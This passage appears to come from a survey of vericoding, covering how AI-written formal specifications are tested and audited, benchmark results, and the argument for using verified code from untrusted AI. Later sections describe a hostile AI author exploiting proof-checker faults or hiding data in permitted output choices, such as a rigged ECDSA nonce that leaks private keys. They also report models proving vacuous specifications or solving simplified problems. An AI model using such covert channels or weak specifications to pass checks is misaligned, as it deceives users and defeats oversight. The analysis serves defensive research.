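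Level 3 is a purely syntactic check, which Vempaty and colleagues call the ensures-binding gate. If a program has postconditions E₁, …, Eₙ, and S is the set of predicates and functions in the specification file, the gate requires

n ≥ 1, and some Eᵢ names a member of S.

They warn that a meaningful postcondition can fail this check. For example, `ensures r == 2 * x` completely specifies a function that doubles a number, but it fails because it names nothing from the specification file. A postcondition can also pass just by naming a predicate that is always true. So the 1.9% doesn't measure the share of proofs that are meaningful. The level 2 figure is better evidence, because a file without any postcondition can't prove anything general about the answers, and 94.7% of accepted HumanEval files had none.

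The second experiment used the researchers' own system, VCG, which also runs on Opus 4.7. One of its agents writes the specification, and the system rejects any component that fails the ensures-binding gate. The researchers then ran the fully verified programs on hidden tests:

| Rust benchmark | Attempts | Fully verified | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
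| LeetCode problems from VeriContest | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

The obvious explanation for these failures is a weak specification, but they could also come from errors in the test software or in the system's translation of its programs from Dafny to Rust. Vempaty and colleagues do not estimate how much each cause contributed.

VeriContest also checked the specifications directly. Of the 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) had specifications that passed these checks. The other programs were proved against specifications that did not pass. If someone later rewrites one of those programs, the old specification may not catch their mistakes.

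All these figures come from one model family, and from systems where AI writes the specification or there is none. In vericoding proper, the user supplies the specification, but people also write weak ones, so the same tests are useful there.

### Right and wrong answers as test cases

The simplest test of a specification is to try it on examples. A positive example pairs an input *x* with a right answer *y*, and a negative example pairs it with a wrong answer *y′*. A good specification satisfies

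P(x) and Q(x, y) for the positive example, and P(x) and not Q(x, y′) for the negative one.

Two examples show that the postcondition "the result is at least 0" is both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because it rejects the right answer -2 for [-4, -2], and too weak because it accepts the wrong answer 0 for [5, 3, 7].

Xie and colleagues automated this for VeriContest with a tool called Post2Exe, which translates a Verus postcondition into a Rust program that accepts or rejects a given answer. In one problem, the function must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or -1 twice if the number is absent. The specification didn't require each position to be -1 or non-negative, so it accepted [-9, -8]. Post2Exe found 60 weak postconditions in the benchmark, although people had already reviewed the specifications. It could translate only 85% of the postconditions.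 Some of the others concern infinitely many values, which no program can try one by one, so people had to review them.

To measure what such tests miss, Wang and colleagues took correct specifications, made one deliberate change to each, and ran their test examples on the changed versions.

| Change to a correct specification | Changes detected |
|---|---|
| Stronger precondition | 391 of 394 |
| Weaker precondition | 46 of 62 |
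| Weaker postcondition | 334 of 415 |
| Stronger postcondition | 0 of 72 |

The result in the last row follows from how they built the test. They kept a change only if the existing program still met the new specification, and they got the expected answers by running a reference program that presumably behaves the same way. Suppose the program always returns the first position of a number, and someone tightens the postcondition from "a position" to "the first position". Every expected answer still passes. Only answers from a different correct program could reveal the problem, so it makes sense to collect positive examples from several programs.

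The other misses came from gaps in the test examples. In one task, a precondition required *N* to be above 0 and an array to have length *N*. Deleting the first requirement made *N* = 0 a valid input, but every invalid input in the tests also had an array of the wrong length, so the weakened precondition still rejected them all.

Passing the tests is only moderate evidence that a specification is correct. Verus could prove equivalence to the reference for only 63.2% of the AI-written specifications that passed every available example.

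### Mutated programs

Good negative examples are hard to invent, so many projects produce them by mutation: making small changes to a correct program and recording the wrong answers that result. Xie and colleagues had a language model write five plausible but faulty versions of each program, used a standard tool to make further changes to the code, and also altered some correct answers. The median problem had 2,610 negative examples, about ten times the number of positive ones. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose wrong answers directly, such as values that are off by one. It scores a specification by the share of these answers that the specification rejects, and uses the score as a reward in training.

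*POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) uses mutation more strictly, counting a set of postconditions as complete only if it distinguishes every faulty version from the original. It describes this as a practical proxy for completeness, not a definitive measure, since a specification can reject every fault tried and still permit others.

A mutated program isn't always wrong, however. If someone changes `>` to `>=` in the loop of `Largest`, the program sometimes replaces *m* with an equal number but still returns the same answer, so accepting this version isn't a defect in the specification. Altered answers cause the same problem when a question has several right ones, as *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) points out. In the list [7, 7], both 0 and 1 are positions of the number 7, so a test that changes the answer from 0 to 1 and expects a rejection would penalise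 a good specification.

### Equivalence proofs

Examples cover only some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. If a trusted reference specification exists, with precondition P₀ and postcondition Q₀, Wang and colleagues have Verus try to prove four implications:

- P₀ ⇒ P, so the new specification excludes no valid input.
- P ⇒ P₀, so it admits no extra input.
- Q ⇒ Q₀, so it permits no extra output.
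- Q₀ ⇒ Q, so it rejects no permitted output.

The proof that fails suggests what to fix. For example, one function returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. An AI-written specification required the result to have the minimum length, but not to belong to the collection. For the collection [1, 2] and [3], this specification would accept [9]. Q ⇒ Q₀ is therefore false, which means the AI-written postcondition is too weak.

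The meanings of "sound" and "complete" vary between papers. Xie and colleagues call a specification complete if no wrong program satisfies it. Wang and colleagues call much the same property soundness, and use "complete" for a specification that isn't too strong.

A failed equivalence proof may only mean that Verus needed more help. The reference can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 suspicious references among their 762, more than half of which came from the vericoding benchmark, and judged 36 of the 61 to be probably defective. After they added a missing guarantee to one of these, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed against it proved equivalent.

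Zeng and colleagues avoid the need for a reference by comparing the specification with the program itself. Ordinary verification shows that the program *f* meets the specification. Their equivalence score also requires the converse, that the specification permits no answer except the program's:

if P(x) and Q(x, y), then y = f(x).

Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers *a* and *b*, and its only postcondition is that the result is at least *a*. The check introduces an arbitrary value, assumes only that it is at least *a*, and has Dafny try to prove that it equals the function's result. The proof fails because, for *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, the value 1 satisfies the postcondition but the function returns 5.

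Zeng and colleagues applied the score to three older Dafny collections. In DafnySynthesis, 76% of the programs passed, compared with 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench. DafnyBench's low score is unsurprising because its creators never intended its specifications to be complete. The DafnySynthesis result is more informative because experts had written 50 of its programs and specifications by hand. An earlier review had found faults in five of these, and Zeng and colleagues found nine more faulty examples. They could repair only 8 of the 14.

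Some of these failures may come from the check rather than the specification. For example, Zeng and colleagues fault the specification of a function that swaps an array's first and last elements because it doesn't require the array's length to stay the same. An array's length never changes in Dafny, so adding that requirement would guarantee the user nothing new. It probably matters only because the check compares two separate arrays.

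The score also fails any specification that deliberately permits several answers, such as "return any position of the number". And it doesn't detect when the program and the specification are both wrong. A program that always returns 0 would pass if the postcondition were that the result equals 0. This happened with GPT-5 on a set of new, harder problems. It had the highest rate of matching programs and specifications, at 2.65%, but many of its programs solved a simplified version of the problem. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step that translates the specification back into ordinary language, so the user can compare it with the original request.

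### Consistency between code, specification and description

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a check that uses ordinary-language descriptions. The check takes a program, its specification and a description, and compares each pair in both directions. Dafny verifies that the program meets the specification. For each of the other five comparisons, a language model reconstructs one item using only one of the others, and the check fails if the reconstruction doesn't match the original.

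One example is a program that finds the largest element of an array. GPT-4 wrote a new specification from the description, and Dafny proved it equivalent to the original. GPT-4 also wrote a new program from the original specification alone, with the function renamed `foo` so that its name would not reveal what it does. The new program matched the original program on five test inputs.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 60 textbook programs. With up to ten tries at each comparison, it accepted 52 of the 60 correct sets. It rejected all 240 faulty sets, all of which Dafny alone would have accepted.

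The individual comparisons were much less reliable than all of them together. In 60 of the faulty sets, the researchers had weakened the specification and left everything else correct. Writing a program from the specification should expose such a weakness, but it caught only 16 of the 60, presumably because GPT-4 often guessed what the weakened specification was for and wrote the usual program. Writing a specification from the description caught all 60, because Dafny could compare the two specifications exactly.

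The method assumes that every input has exactly one right answer, and it compares programs on only five inputs. GPT-4 often overlooked missing details when it compared two descriptions. If the same misunderstanding affects the program, the specification and the description, they will agree and pass the check. Sun and colleagues left this case out of their test.

A simpler approach is to have a language model read the specification and judge it. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tested this by having GPT-5.3 Codex judge 527 specifications that the same model had written. Test cases had shown 191 of them to be wrong, and the judge approved 49 of these, about a quarter. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed the tests. A model may overlook the same errors when reviewing a specification as it did when writing it, so a different model might do better, but a judge's approval still can't replace running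 examples.

### Proofs that no program can succeed

An AI agent that fails to satisfy a specification may lack skill, or the specification may be impossible. *Vero* lets an agent settle the question by proving that the specification is at fault. Let *S*(*impl*) mean that the implementation *impl* satisfies the specification *S*, and let 𝒮 be the set of all specifications in a repository. The audit accepts three kinds of proof:

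1. ¬ ⋀_{S ∈ 𝒮} S(canonical). The implementation supplied with the task, called canonical, violates at least one specification.
2. ¬ ∃ impl, S(impl), for some S in 𝒮. No implementation at all satisfies *S*.
3. (∀ S ∈ 𝒮′, ∃ impl, S(impl)) ∧ ¬ ∃ impl, ⋀_{S ∈ 𝒮′} S(impl), for some 𝒮′ ⊆ 𝒮. Each specification in the group 𝒮′ is satisfiable, but no implementation satisfies the whole group.

The first kind applies when the agent has to prove existing code correct. It doesn't show whether the code or the specification is wrong, so a person has to decide. The key-value store with its absurd comparison functions is an example of the second kind, and the two Base64 requirements are an example of the third. The Base64 proof was very short because it only had to show that the character code for "=" lies between those for "9" and "A".

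While building the benchmark, the researchers used two AI agents to audit the specifications. The agents found 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 repositories, and the researchers repaired all 38 before the final tests. Eighteen contained a mistranslated definition, 16 of them in a single repository, and another 17 lacked a condition. For example, three specifications required that combining two bit strings give a result as long as the first. The program cuts the result to the length of the shorter string, so the requirement fails whenever the second string is shorter. The researchers added the condition that both strings have the same length.

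Repairs need testing too. Four other specifications compared the number of 1s in a string with a limit, and they failed for strings so long that the count no longer fitted into 64 bits. The second auditor showed that the first correction still failed for such strings, so the researchers added a condition that excludes them. For these four specifications and the three about string length, the researchers also proved that the supplied program satisfies the repaired specification, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a new counterexample.

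The audit can detect only specifications that are too strong or contradictory. A weak or vacuous specification is easy to satisfy, so it can't be proved impossible. *Vero* acknowledges that the audit can't establish whether a specification is right or complete, and reports that people reviewed every specification by hand.

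## Who writes the specification

Every way of testing a specification relies on someone who knows which answers are right. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user would expect [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another would expect [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that occurs more than once. Both readings can be specified precisely, and an AI system could write a program for either and prove it correct. The proof would not show whether the system had picked the reading the user meant.

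A proof can't show that a specification matches the user's intention, because a proof connects one formal statement to another and an intention isn't a formal statement. Writing the intention down in logic would produce a second specification, which might also differ from what the user meant. Lahiri therefore calls the user the only oracle for a specification, meaning the only source of right answers to check it against. In December 2025 Keles concluded that when an AI system translates ordinary language into logic, the translation belongs to the trusted base.

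### Three ways to divide the work

In the original division of labour, as Tegmark described it, a person writes the formal specification and the AI system does everything else. That person is responsible for the whole specification, including what it leaves out. If a database discards data because the specification didn't require it to keep them, the person who wrote the specification made the mistake.

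Few people can write formal specifications. The newsletter post *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* says that getting non-programmers to write in a formal language seems impossible, and cites Cucumber, a testing tool meant for business staff, as a failed attempt. People who know programming better than logic can use a slow, obviously correct program as the specification, as de Moura suggests in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026).

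If the AI system drafts the specification and a person approves it, the person is still responsible for it, but has to find the mistakes in text they didn't write. Experts miss some of them. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the common elements of two arrays. It required the result to contain only elements found in both arrays, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated test exposed the fault. On the full set of specifications, the same kind of test found three that people had mislabelled and two with copy-and-paste inconsistencies.

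Microsoft Research's *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) similarly warns that even a careful reader can miss subtle faults in the specification of a sorting function, which also limits the number of steps. The researchers therefore also test the specification on small examples.

Most people find it easier to judge an example than a formula. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, therefore looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree and asks the user about them. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Answering no rules out every program that keeps repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged 84% of AI-written programs correctly when they used TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and tested how well developers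 judged programs rather than specifications, but the same questions could also distinguish between candidate specifications.

In the remaining arrangement, the AI system writes the specification alone. The person is then responsible for the original request and for using the result without anyone having checked how the AI system understood that request. The proof still rules out mistakes in turning that understanding into code, but the understanding itself may be badly wrong. Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, report a test in which researchers had Claude write a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several computers and coordinates them by a method called Raft. Claude returned more or less the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but described little that was specific to Etcd. Across the leading AI systems, such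 formal models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

### Specifications for 500 real software issues

Most studies of AI-written specifications use short exercises with precise descriptions. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. Nearly half come from the web framework Django. Each issue comes with the fix that the project's developers adopted and hidden tests that a new fix must pass. The developers' fixes are small, with a median of four lines added and two removed.

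In one of these issues, the plotting library Matplotlib cuts off part of certain histograms because it calculates the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires the tightest box around all the points, meaning that no point lies outside the box and each of its four sides touches at least one point. These are much the same two conditions as in `Largest`, applied to every side.

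An AI agent wrote each specification after reading the issue, the developers' fix, the faulty code and the hidden tests. It also translated the fixed and the faulty code into the language of a verification tool. It did both for each of three tools: Nagini, which verifies Python; Velvet, which works inside Lean; and plain Lean. If a fix called functions that it didn't change, the agent could describe them in axioms instead of verifying them. The Matplotlib fix, for example, relies on an axiom that one existing function returns all the original points when set to keep them. Fuzzing compared each axiom with the real function. Of the 500 issues, 350 needed no axioms with any of the tools.

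A specification then had to pass a series of checks, and any counterexample sent it back for revision. The main ones were these:

- The fixed code had to verify and the faulty code had to fail.
- Most small mutations of the fixed code had to fail too.
- The translated program had to give the same results as the real Python code on at least 100,000 generated inputs.
- Language models tried to find correct code that the specification rejected, or wrong code that it accepted.
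- Another language model tried to work out the fix from the specification. If it succeeded, the specification gave too much away to be used in a test.

All 500 issues ended up with specifications that passed in every tool. Language models did nearly all of this work, and people inspected only some of the results by hand. The researchers state that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an informal intention. Their evidence of the intention was the issue, the tests and the fix.

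### What a correct specification was worth

Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to resolve the same issues under several conditions. An issue counts as resolved if the agent's patch passes the hidden tests. The figures for conditions that involve a verification tool are averages over the three tools.

| What the agent had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| The same, with a verifier and instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
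| The issue, the code and the places to edit | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 95.1% |

Giving an agent a correct specification raised the rate by ten points. About three of those points probably came from the specification also showing the agent where to edit. The rate did not rise when the agent wrote its own specification.

The 95.1% is best read as an upper limit on what a person's specification would achieve. An agent that had already seen the right fix wrote the specifications, so the specifications could settle questions the issue left open. Someone who writes a specification before any fix exists doesn't have that advantage.

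Ma, Mikek and colleagues also examined the 425 patches that had passed the hidden tests in the first condition. A language model wrote new tests for each, looking for one that the developers' fix would pass and the agent's patch would fail. It found such a test for 134 patches, or 31.5% of the 425. The paper reports this as 26.8%, or about a quarter of the patches that passed, but 26.8% is the share of all 500 issues. Some of the 134 patches may differ from the fix only in behaviour that the issue left open, though that is unlikely to explain all of them.

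With a specification in structured English, 97.8% of issues counted as resolved on the hidden tests, the highest rate, but only 80.0% still did after the search for counterexamples. With the formal specifications, also requiring a proof lowered the rate only from 95.1% to 94.2%. The paper concludes that a specification has to be formal to make up for incomplete tests. The comparison somewhat favours the formal specifications, because the two groups faced different checks. The search could reject a patch for any difference from the developers' fix, while a proof covers only what the specification requires.

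### How good the agent's own specifications were

The paper's audit results for AI-written specifications come from two experiments. In both, three language models judged each specification on five criteria, and it passed if a majority accepted it on all five.

| Specifications in the audit | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Written as a separate task, for all 500 issues | 56% | 44% |
| Written while repairing the code, where the patch passed the hidden tests | 49% | 51% |
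| Written while repairing the code, where the patch failed them | 8% | 92% |

The 56% comes from a separate task, in which the agent had to deliver only a specification and a program that met it, so it is not an average of the two lower rows. The agent resolved about 85% of the issues, so those rows imply that roughly 43% of the specifications written during repairs would pass.

The gap between 51% and 92% shows that bad specifications and bad patches tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other, because a confusing issue makes both more likely. The 51% is more worrying for a user. When the researchers also required a proof against the agent's own specification, and required the proved program to match the patch, the success rate stayed at about 85%. So nearly all the working patches came with a valid proof, but about half of the specifications behind them were faulty.

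The most common fault was incompleteness. In the separate task, 42.5% of the specifications did not cover all the behaviour the issue concerned, 13.1% rejected correct code, and the other three faults were rarer. If a repair involves three functions and the specification describes only one, code can meet the specification whatever the other two do.

Agents may write better specifications if they know which functions matter. When Ma, Mikek and colleagues told the agent where to edit, it succeeded on 91.1% of issues if it also wrote and verified its own specification, and on 88.2% if it wrote none. The difference is only about 15 issues, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the finding that most of the faulty specifications covered too little.

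### New functions in four languages

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newly written code. Its benchmark has 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model reads a requirement in ordinary language, writes a formal specification, and then has to write a program that a verifier accepts as meeting it. The model may repair the program but can't change the specification.

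The researchers had also listed each problem's obligations by hand. Fixed rules and an SMT solver determine whether the model's specification covers them all, so the check doesn't rely on a language model as a judge. A problem counts as solved only if the specification covers every obligation and the program verifies against it.

On average, four models produced verified programs for 71% of the problems but solved only 44%. So in more than a third of the verified cases, the specification omitted a requirement or expressed it in a form that the comparison couldn't confirm.

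The best results came from Claude Sonnet 5 with CodeNova, the researchers' own system. CodeNova first has the model list the individual requirements and later uses the verifier's errors to repair the program. The table gives the number of problems out of 100.

| Language | Program verified | Verified, with a complete specification | Verified against a supplied specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 77 | 31 | 91 |
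| Java | 97 | 73 | 100 |
| Rust | 97 | 73 | 100 |
| Python | 90 | 85 | 100 |

The model solved 391 of the 400 problems when it was given the specification, and 262 when it had to write the specification too. C was by far the hardest language, probably because a specification for a C function also has to state which memory its pointers may refer to and which memory the function may change.

Better specifications sometimes led to fewer verified programs. Listing the requirements first raised the share of obligations that Kimi-K2.7-Code covered in Rust from 70% to 76%, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60. Some of the new specifications may have been needlessly complicated, but a fuller specification also gives a program more requirements to meet.

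Repairing the program couldn't make up for a bad specification either. For DeepSeek V3.2 in C, repair raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number of problems solved rose only from 8 to 11.

### Can people specify ordinary software?

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, mainly for economic reasons. For most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. That changes once AI systems write the proofs, and people could then stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces. They would still have to define the specification, which takes expertise and careful thought but far less time than writing a proof by hand. AI systems could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and Kleppmann considers the risk of losing subtleties in translation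 manageable. The two studies from September 2026 suggest that this is too optimistic unless someone checks the translation.

A more basic objection comes from *Specifications Don't Exist*, by Galois, a company that verifies software for clients. It contrasts the compiler GCC with a web browser. Verifying GCC would be extremely expensive, but people know how to do it because they know what a compiler should do. Nobody has a precise statement of what a browser should do, so there is nothing to verify it against. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating-system kernels, the famous successes of verification, are unusual in having clear boundaries, fairly simple mathematics, and specifications that their users agree on and that seldom change.

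The PDF format is hard to specify, even though it has a well-maintained standard and many programs can read it. Users tend to blame the program when a document doesn't open, so every PDF reader tries to repair non-standard files in its own way, and two readers may interpret the same file differently. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois could not classify most of the files as either good or bad. Several years of work produced a formal specification that described neither what real readers do nor what they ought to do.

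Clients often can't say whether a specification should allow some behaviour, because they have never thought about that situation. This is a different problem from mistranslating the client's intention, because the client doesn't have one yet. Many programmers would also say that people find out what they want from a program only by using an early version. In such projects nobody can write a complete specification first, although trying to write one can reveal early on which questions are unsettled.

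Specifications also need work after they are first written. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that many changes to ordinary software, perhaps most, also change its formal specification, for instance by giving the output a different shape. Whoever approved the old specification then has to approve the new one.

Another objection concerns the length of specifications. Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all, that a document precise enough to reliably produce a working program has to become something like code. Her example is Symphony, a tool for managing coding agents, which OpenAI published with a specification for other people's agents to build it from. The specification contains formulas, whole algorithms and lists of database fields, and is about a sixth as long as OpenAI's implementation.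 Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony from it in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even after Claude fixed them, the tool made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* replies that a specification describes a set of acceptable programs, and code is only one of them. Someone who wants a web page that converts miles to kilometres may not care which programming framework the page uses, or whether it multiplies by 1.609 or 1.61. If they would be happy with any program in the set, their specification is detailed enough.

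Symphony's document is in ordinary English and no verifier checked the result, so its failure is weak evidence about formal specifications. A formal specification can be short if the right answer has a short description. The central theorem about the compression library lean-zip takes only a few lines because it states that decompressing gives back the original data, and doesn't have to describe how to compress anything. The specification for a program that calculates income tax would have to state all the tax rules, and might well be as long as the program.

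*SWE-Proof* offers some evidence on ordinary software. Ma, Mikek and colleagues also applied their method to a second collection, SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix involves 146 lines, compared with 14 in the first. They built specifications that passed every check in all the tools for 242 of the 266 Python tasks. These covered slightly fewer functions per task than in the first collection, because only a few of the changed lines affected behaviour that the tests observe. In 22 of the remaining 24 tasks, the fix changed nothing that a precondition or postcondition could describe. Most of these fixes only renamed or moved code.

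People can therefore specify many individual changes to ordinary Python programs, at least after the changes have been made. The specifications covered only the functions that mattered for each change, and the developers had already decided what the right behaviour was. Galois's objection is about whole systems and decisions nobody has made yet, so these results don't answer it.

### Partial specifications and tests

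Most of the critics want people to keep using proof but specify less and test more. Galois recommends partial specifications that, like ordinary test cases, are useful immediately and take a development team little effort. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the developer of the testing library Hypothesis describes how its users test chosen properties of a program directly instead of writing a full specification.

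Keles, who wants people to name the properties they have proved, compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, whose simple job engineers can define precisely. A user interface is more like the seat, which depends on comfort and taste, and no formula describes a good one. Engineers can still prove particular facts about an interface, but there is no general notion of correctness to prove.

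Some questions are also easier to settle by testing. Keles would run two programs to find out which is faster on a particular processor, because a proof would need an accurate model of the processor's caches and other internals. Random tests are also useful during a proof attempt. A failed attempt doesn't show that a claim is false, but a test can find a counterexample that does, and save hours of hopeless searching.

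Engineers can also prove a simple version of a program correct, then run it and the fast production version on the same random inputs and compare the results. Keles supports this method, called verification-guided development. Tolmach and Klaus recommend the same comparison when an AI system has translated a program into a proof assistant's language, as agents did with CPython.

### A tool for reviewing intent

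GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) presents a prototype that combines partial proof with tests and moves human review from the code to the team's intentions. GitHub's research group developed it with Microsoft Research and published it in November 2026. PDD stands for "proof-driven development". The work goes as follows:

1. The team states what it wants in ordinary language, for instance that only administrator accounts get administrator tokens.
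2. An AI planning partner reads the existing code, asks the questions that a careful reviewer would ask, and records the answers in a document called the intent artifact. The plan also marks what the team will have to take on trust.
3. Two reviewers must approve the plan.
4. The parts that can be expressed formally become a Verus specification, and Verus has to accept a proof that the coding agent's Rust program meets it.
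5. Tests cover what the proof can't reach, such as a cryptography library from another supplier. A language model also looks for gaps, which go back to the coding agent. Contradictions in the specification go back to the team as decisions to make.
6. The team receives the code with a record of the checks, which distinguishes what Verus proved from what only tests support.

GitHub Next designed PDD Kit partly to avoid what it calls "vibe verification", where a model writes its own specification and proves a property that almost any program would satisfy. The model still writes the Verus text, but it starts from answers that people have given to questions and approved. That should help with the most common fault reported in *SWE-Proof*, since the questions can cover behaviour that the original request didn't mention.

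The tool requires no background in formal methods, so many reviewers will be able to judge the intent artifact but not the Verus specification derived from it. If nobody reads the formal text, the project is closer to joint generation than to vericoding, and the step from the artifact to Verus is part of the trusted base. Reviewers could test that step without learning Verus if the tool also showed them concrete cases with the result the specification requires for each, much as TiCoder does with programs. For the rule about tokens, a useful case would be an administrator whose account is suspended.

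## The case for vericoding as a way to use AI that is not trusted

If a checked proof shows that a program meets its specification, it shouldn't matter who wrote the program. People could then use code even from an AI system that they suspect of working against them. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, whoever wrote them.
2. The specification rules out the harms that matter.
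3. The model of the programming language, the machine and its surroundings is accurate.
4. The computer runs the code only as proved.

Therefore people can use the code without trusting its author.

The argument can be written with sets. Call everything that happens in one run of a program a behaviour. Let M be the behaviours that the model allows the program, S those that the specification permits, H the harmful ones, and R those that occur when the program really runs. A valid proof establishes M ⊆ S. If the specification rules out the harms, S ∩ H is empty. If the model is accurate and the computer runs the proved code, R ⊆ M. It follows that

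R ⊆ M ⊆ S, so R ∩ H = ∅.

This reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. It doesn't depend on who wrote the program, unless the AI system that wrote it also drafted the specification, built the model of the machine or controls what gets installed.

Each premise is also harder to satisfy when the program's author is hostile rather than careless. Suppose only one program in a billion would exploit some gap in a specification. A programmer making honest mistakes will almost certainly not write such a program, but a hostile AI system can search for one.

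### Provably safe systems and guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made an ambitious version of the argument in *Provably Safe Systems*. They proposed building powerful AI systems that provably satisfy requirements people specify, and called this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They started from proof-carrying code and argued that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible.

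They wanted to extend this to physical machines. Their "provable contract" is secure hardware that permits an action only after checking that the action complies with a formal specification. A "meta-contract" uses the same kind of check to control who may create or change these contracts.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), who included Tegmark and Omohundro, gave the approach a general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability. For example, it might limit how much the system can raise the risk of some harm above the risk if it did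 nothing:

Pr(harm | the system acts) − Pr(harm | it does nothing) ≤ ε.

Vericoding is a special case in which the world model covers only a programming language and a computer, and the proof is about an ordinary program. Such a proof is far easier than one about an AI system acting in the world.

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice has moved toward the easier problem. Dalrymple founded the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research funding agency. In 2024 the programme set out to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which would verify what an AI system proposes before it takes effect. Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is ARIA's technical advisor. In the May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international consensus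 on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training its own models to building verification tools because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected. Its first application is now cybersecurity.

Others have made the same shift. The newsletter on guaranteed safe AI took up AI security in *Can We Secure AI with Formal Methods?* (2025). Tegmark helped create the vericoding benchmark. Clark Barrett, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, is involved in the company &Truth. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists &Truth among several new efforts to prove AI-written software correct. None of this refutes the original proposal, but the people who made it now write most of their proofs about software.

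They also differ on how much trust is needed. ARIA's 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Ammann agrees that AI agents can help "without needing to be blindly trusted", but adds that how much they help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The two statements are compatible. A checker cannot stop an uncooperative AI system from failing to deliver a proof or from delivering a needlessly slow program.

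### An author who wants the checker to fail

Soundness is the best supported of the four premises, although AI models found several faults in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026 when people asked them to. An AI system needs only one such fault to deceive its user. Independent checkers and an isolated environment reduce the risk.

After developers fix a fault in the kernel, users can also run every stored proof through it again to find the ones that relied on the fault. Rechecking doesn't undo whatever the program did in the meantime, so it makes sense to wait before using a proof that depends on a rarely used part of the logic. Users of Dafny and Verus normally have no stored proof to recheck, so they lack this defence.

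### The choices a specification leaves open

Many programs can satisfy one specification, and the AI system chooses among them. If the specification permits N outputs for some input, the program can convey log₂ N bits by its choice of output. For example, a function that may return any position of the number 7 in [7, 7] can return 0 or 1, and that choice conveys one bit. Since data usually have many valid compressed forms, a hostile compressor could satisfy lean-zip's round-trip theorem and still hide a message through which form it outputs.

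Digital signatures give a more serious example. In ECDSA, a widely used scheme, the signer has a private key *d*. To sign a message with hash value *h*, the program chooses a secret number *k*, computes a number *r* from it, and then computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n,

where *n* is a fixed, public prime number. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). A natural specification would require that every signature pass the standard verification test. Almost any *k* meets this requirement, so an AI system could write a program that picks *k* by a rule that only the AI system knows, and honestly prove that all its signatures are valid. But anyone who knows *k* can rearrange the formula to get

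d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n.

A single signature would then reveal the private key. The checker and the proof have no faults, and tests would pass because the signatures are valid.

A specification can prevent this by leaving the program less choice. A published method computes *k* from the private key and the message, so each message has exactly one correct signature. If the specification requires this method, the program can't hide anything in its output. A proof that the program always gives the same output as a slow reference program has the same effect.

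Even then, the program may leak secrets through the time it takes. To exclude this, cryptographers prove a property of two runs instead of one. Let T(x, d) be the sequence of instructions and memory addresses that the program uses on public input *x* and secret *d*. The requirement is that

T(x, d₁) = T(x, d₂) for every *x* and every pair of secrets *d₁* and *d₂*.

An ordinary postcondition relates the input of one run to its output, so it can't express this property directly. Researchers have proved it for many small cryptographic functions.

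A specification for a larger program can't determine every output, since a web page, for example, can look right in countless ways. But the people who write it can limit what else the program can access. A program that can't open files or network connections has few ways to use a hidden message, and people can state such limits without knowing what an attacker would do. The program's author still has some freedom in choosing the outputs, but a hostile author can do much less with it. The safety policies of early proof-carrying code set roughly this kind of limit.

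### Harms without a formal definition

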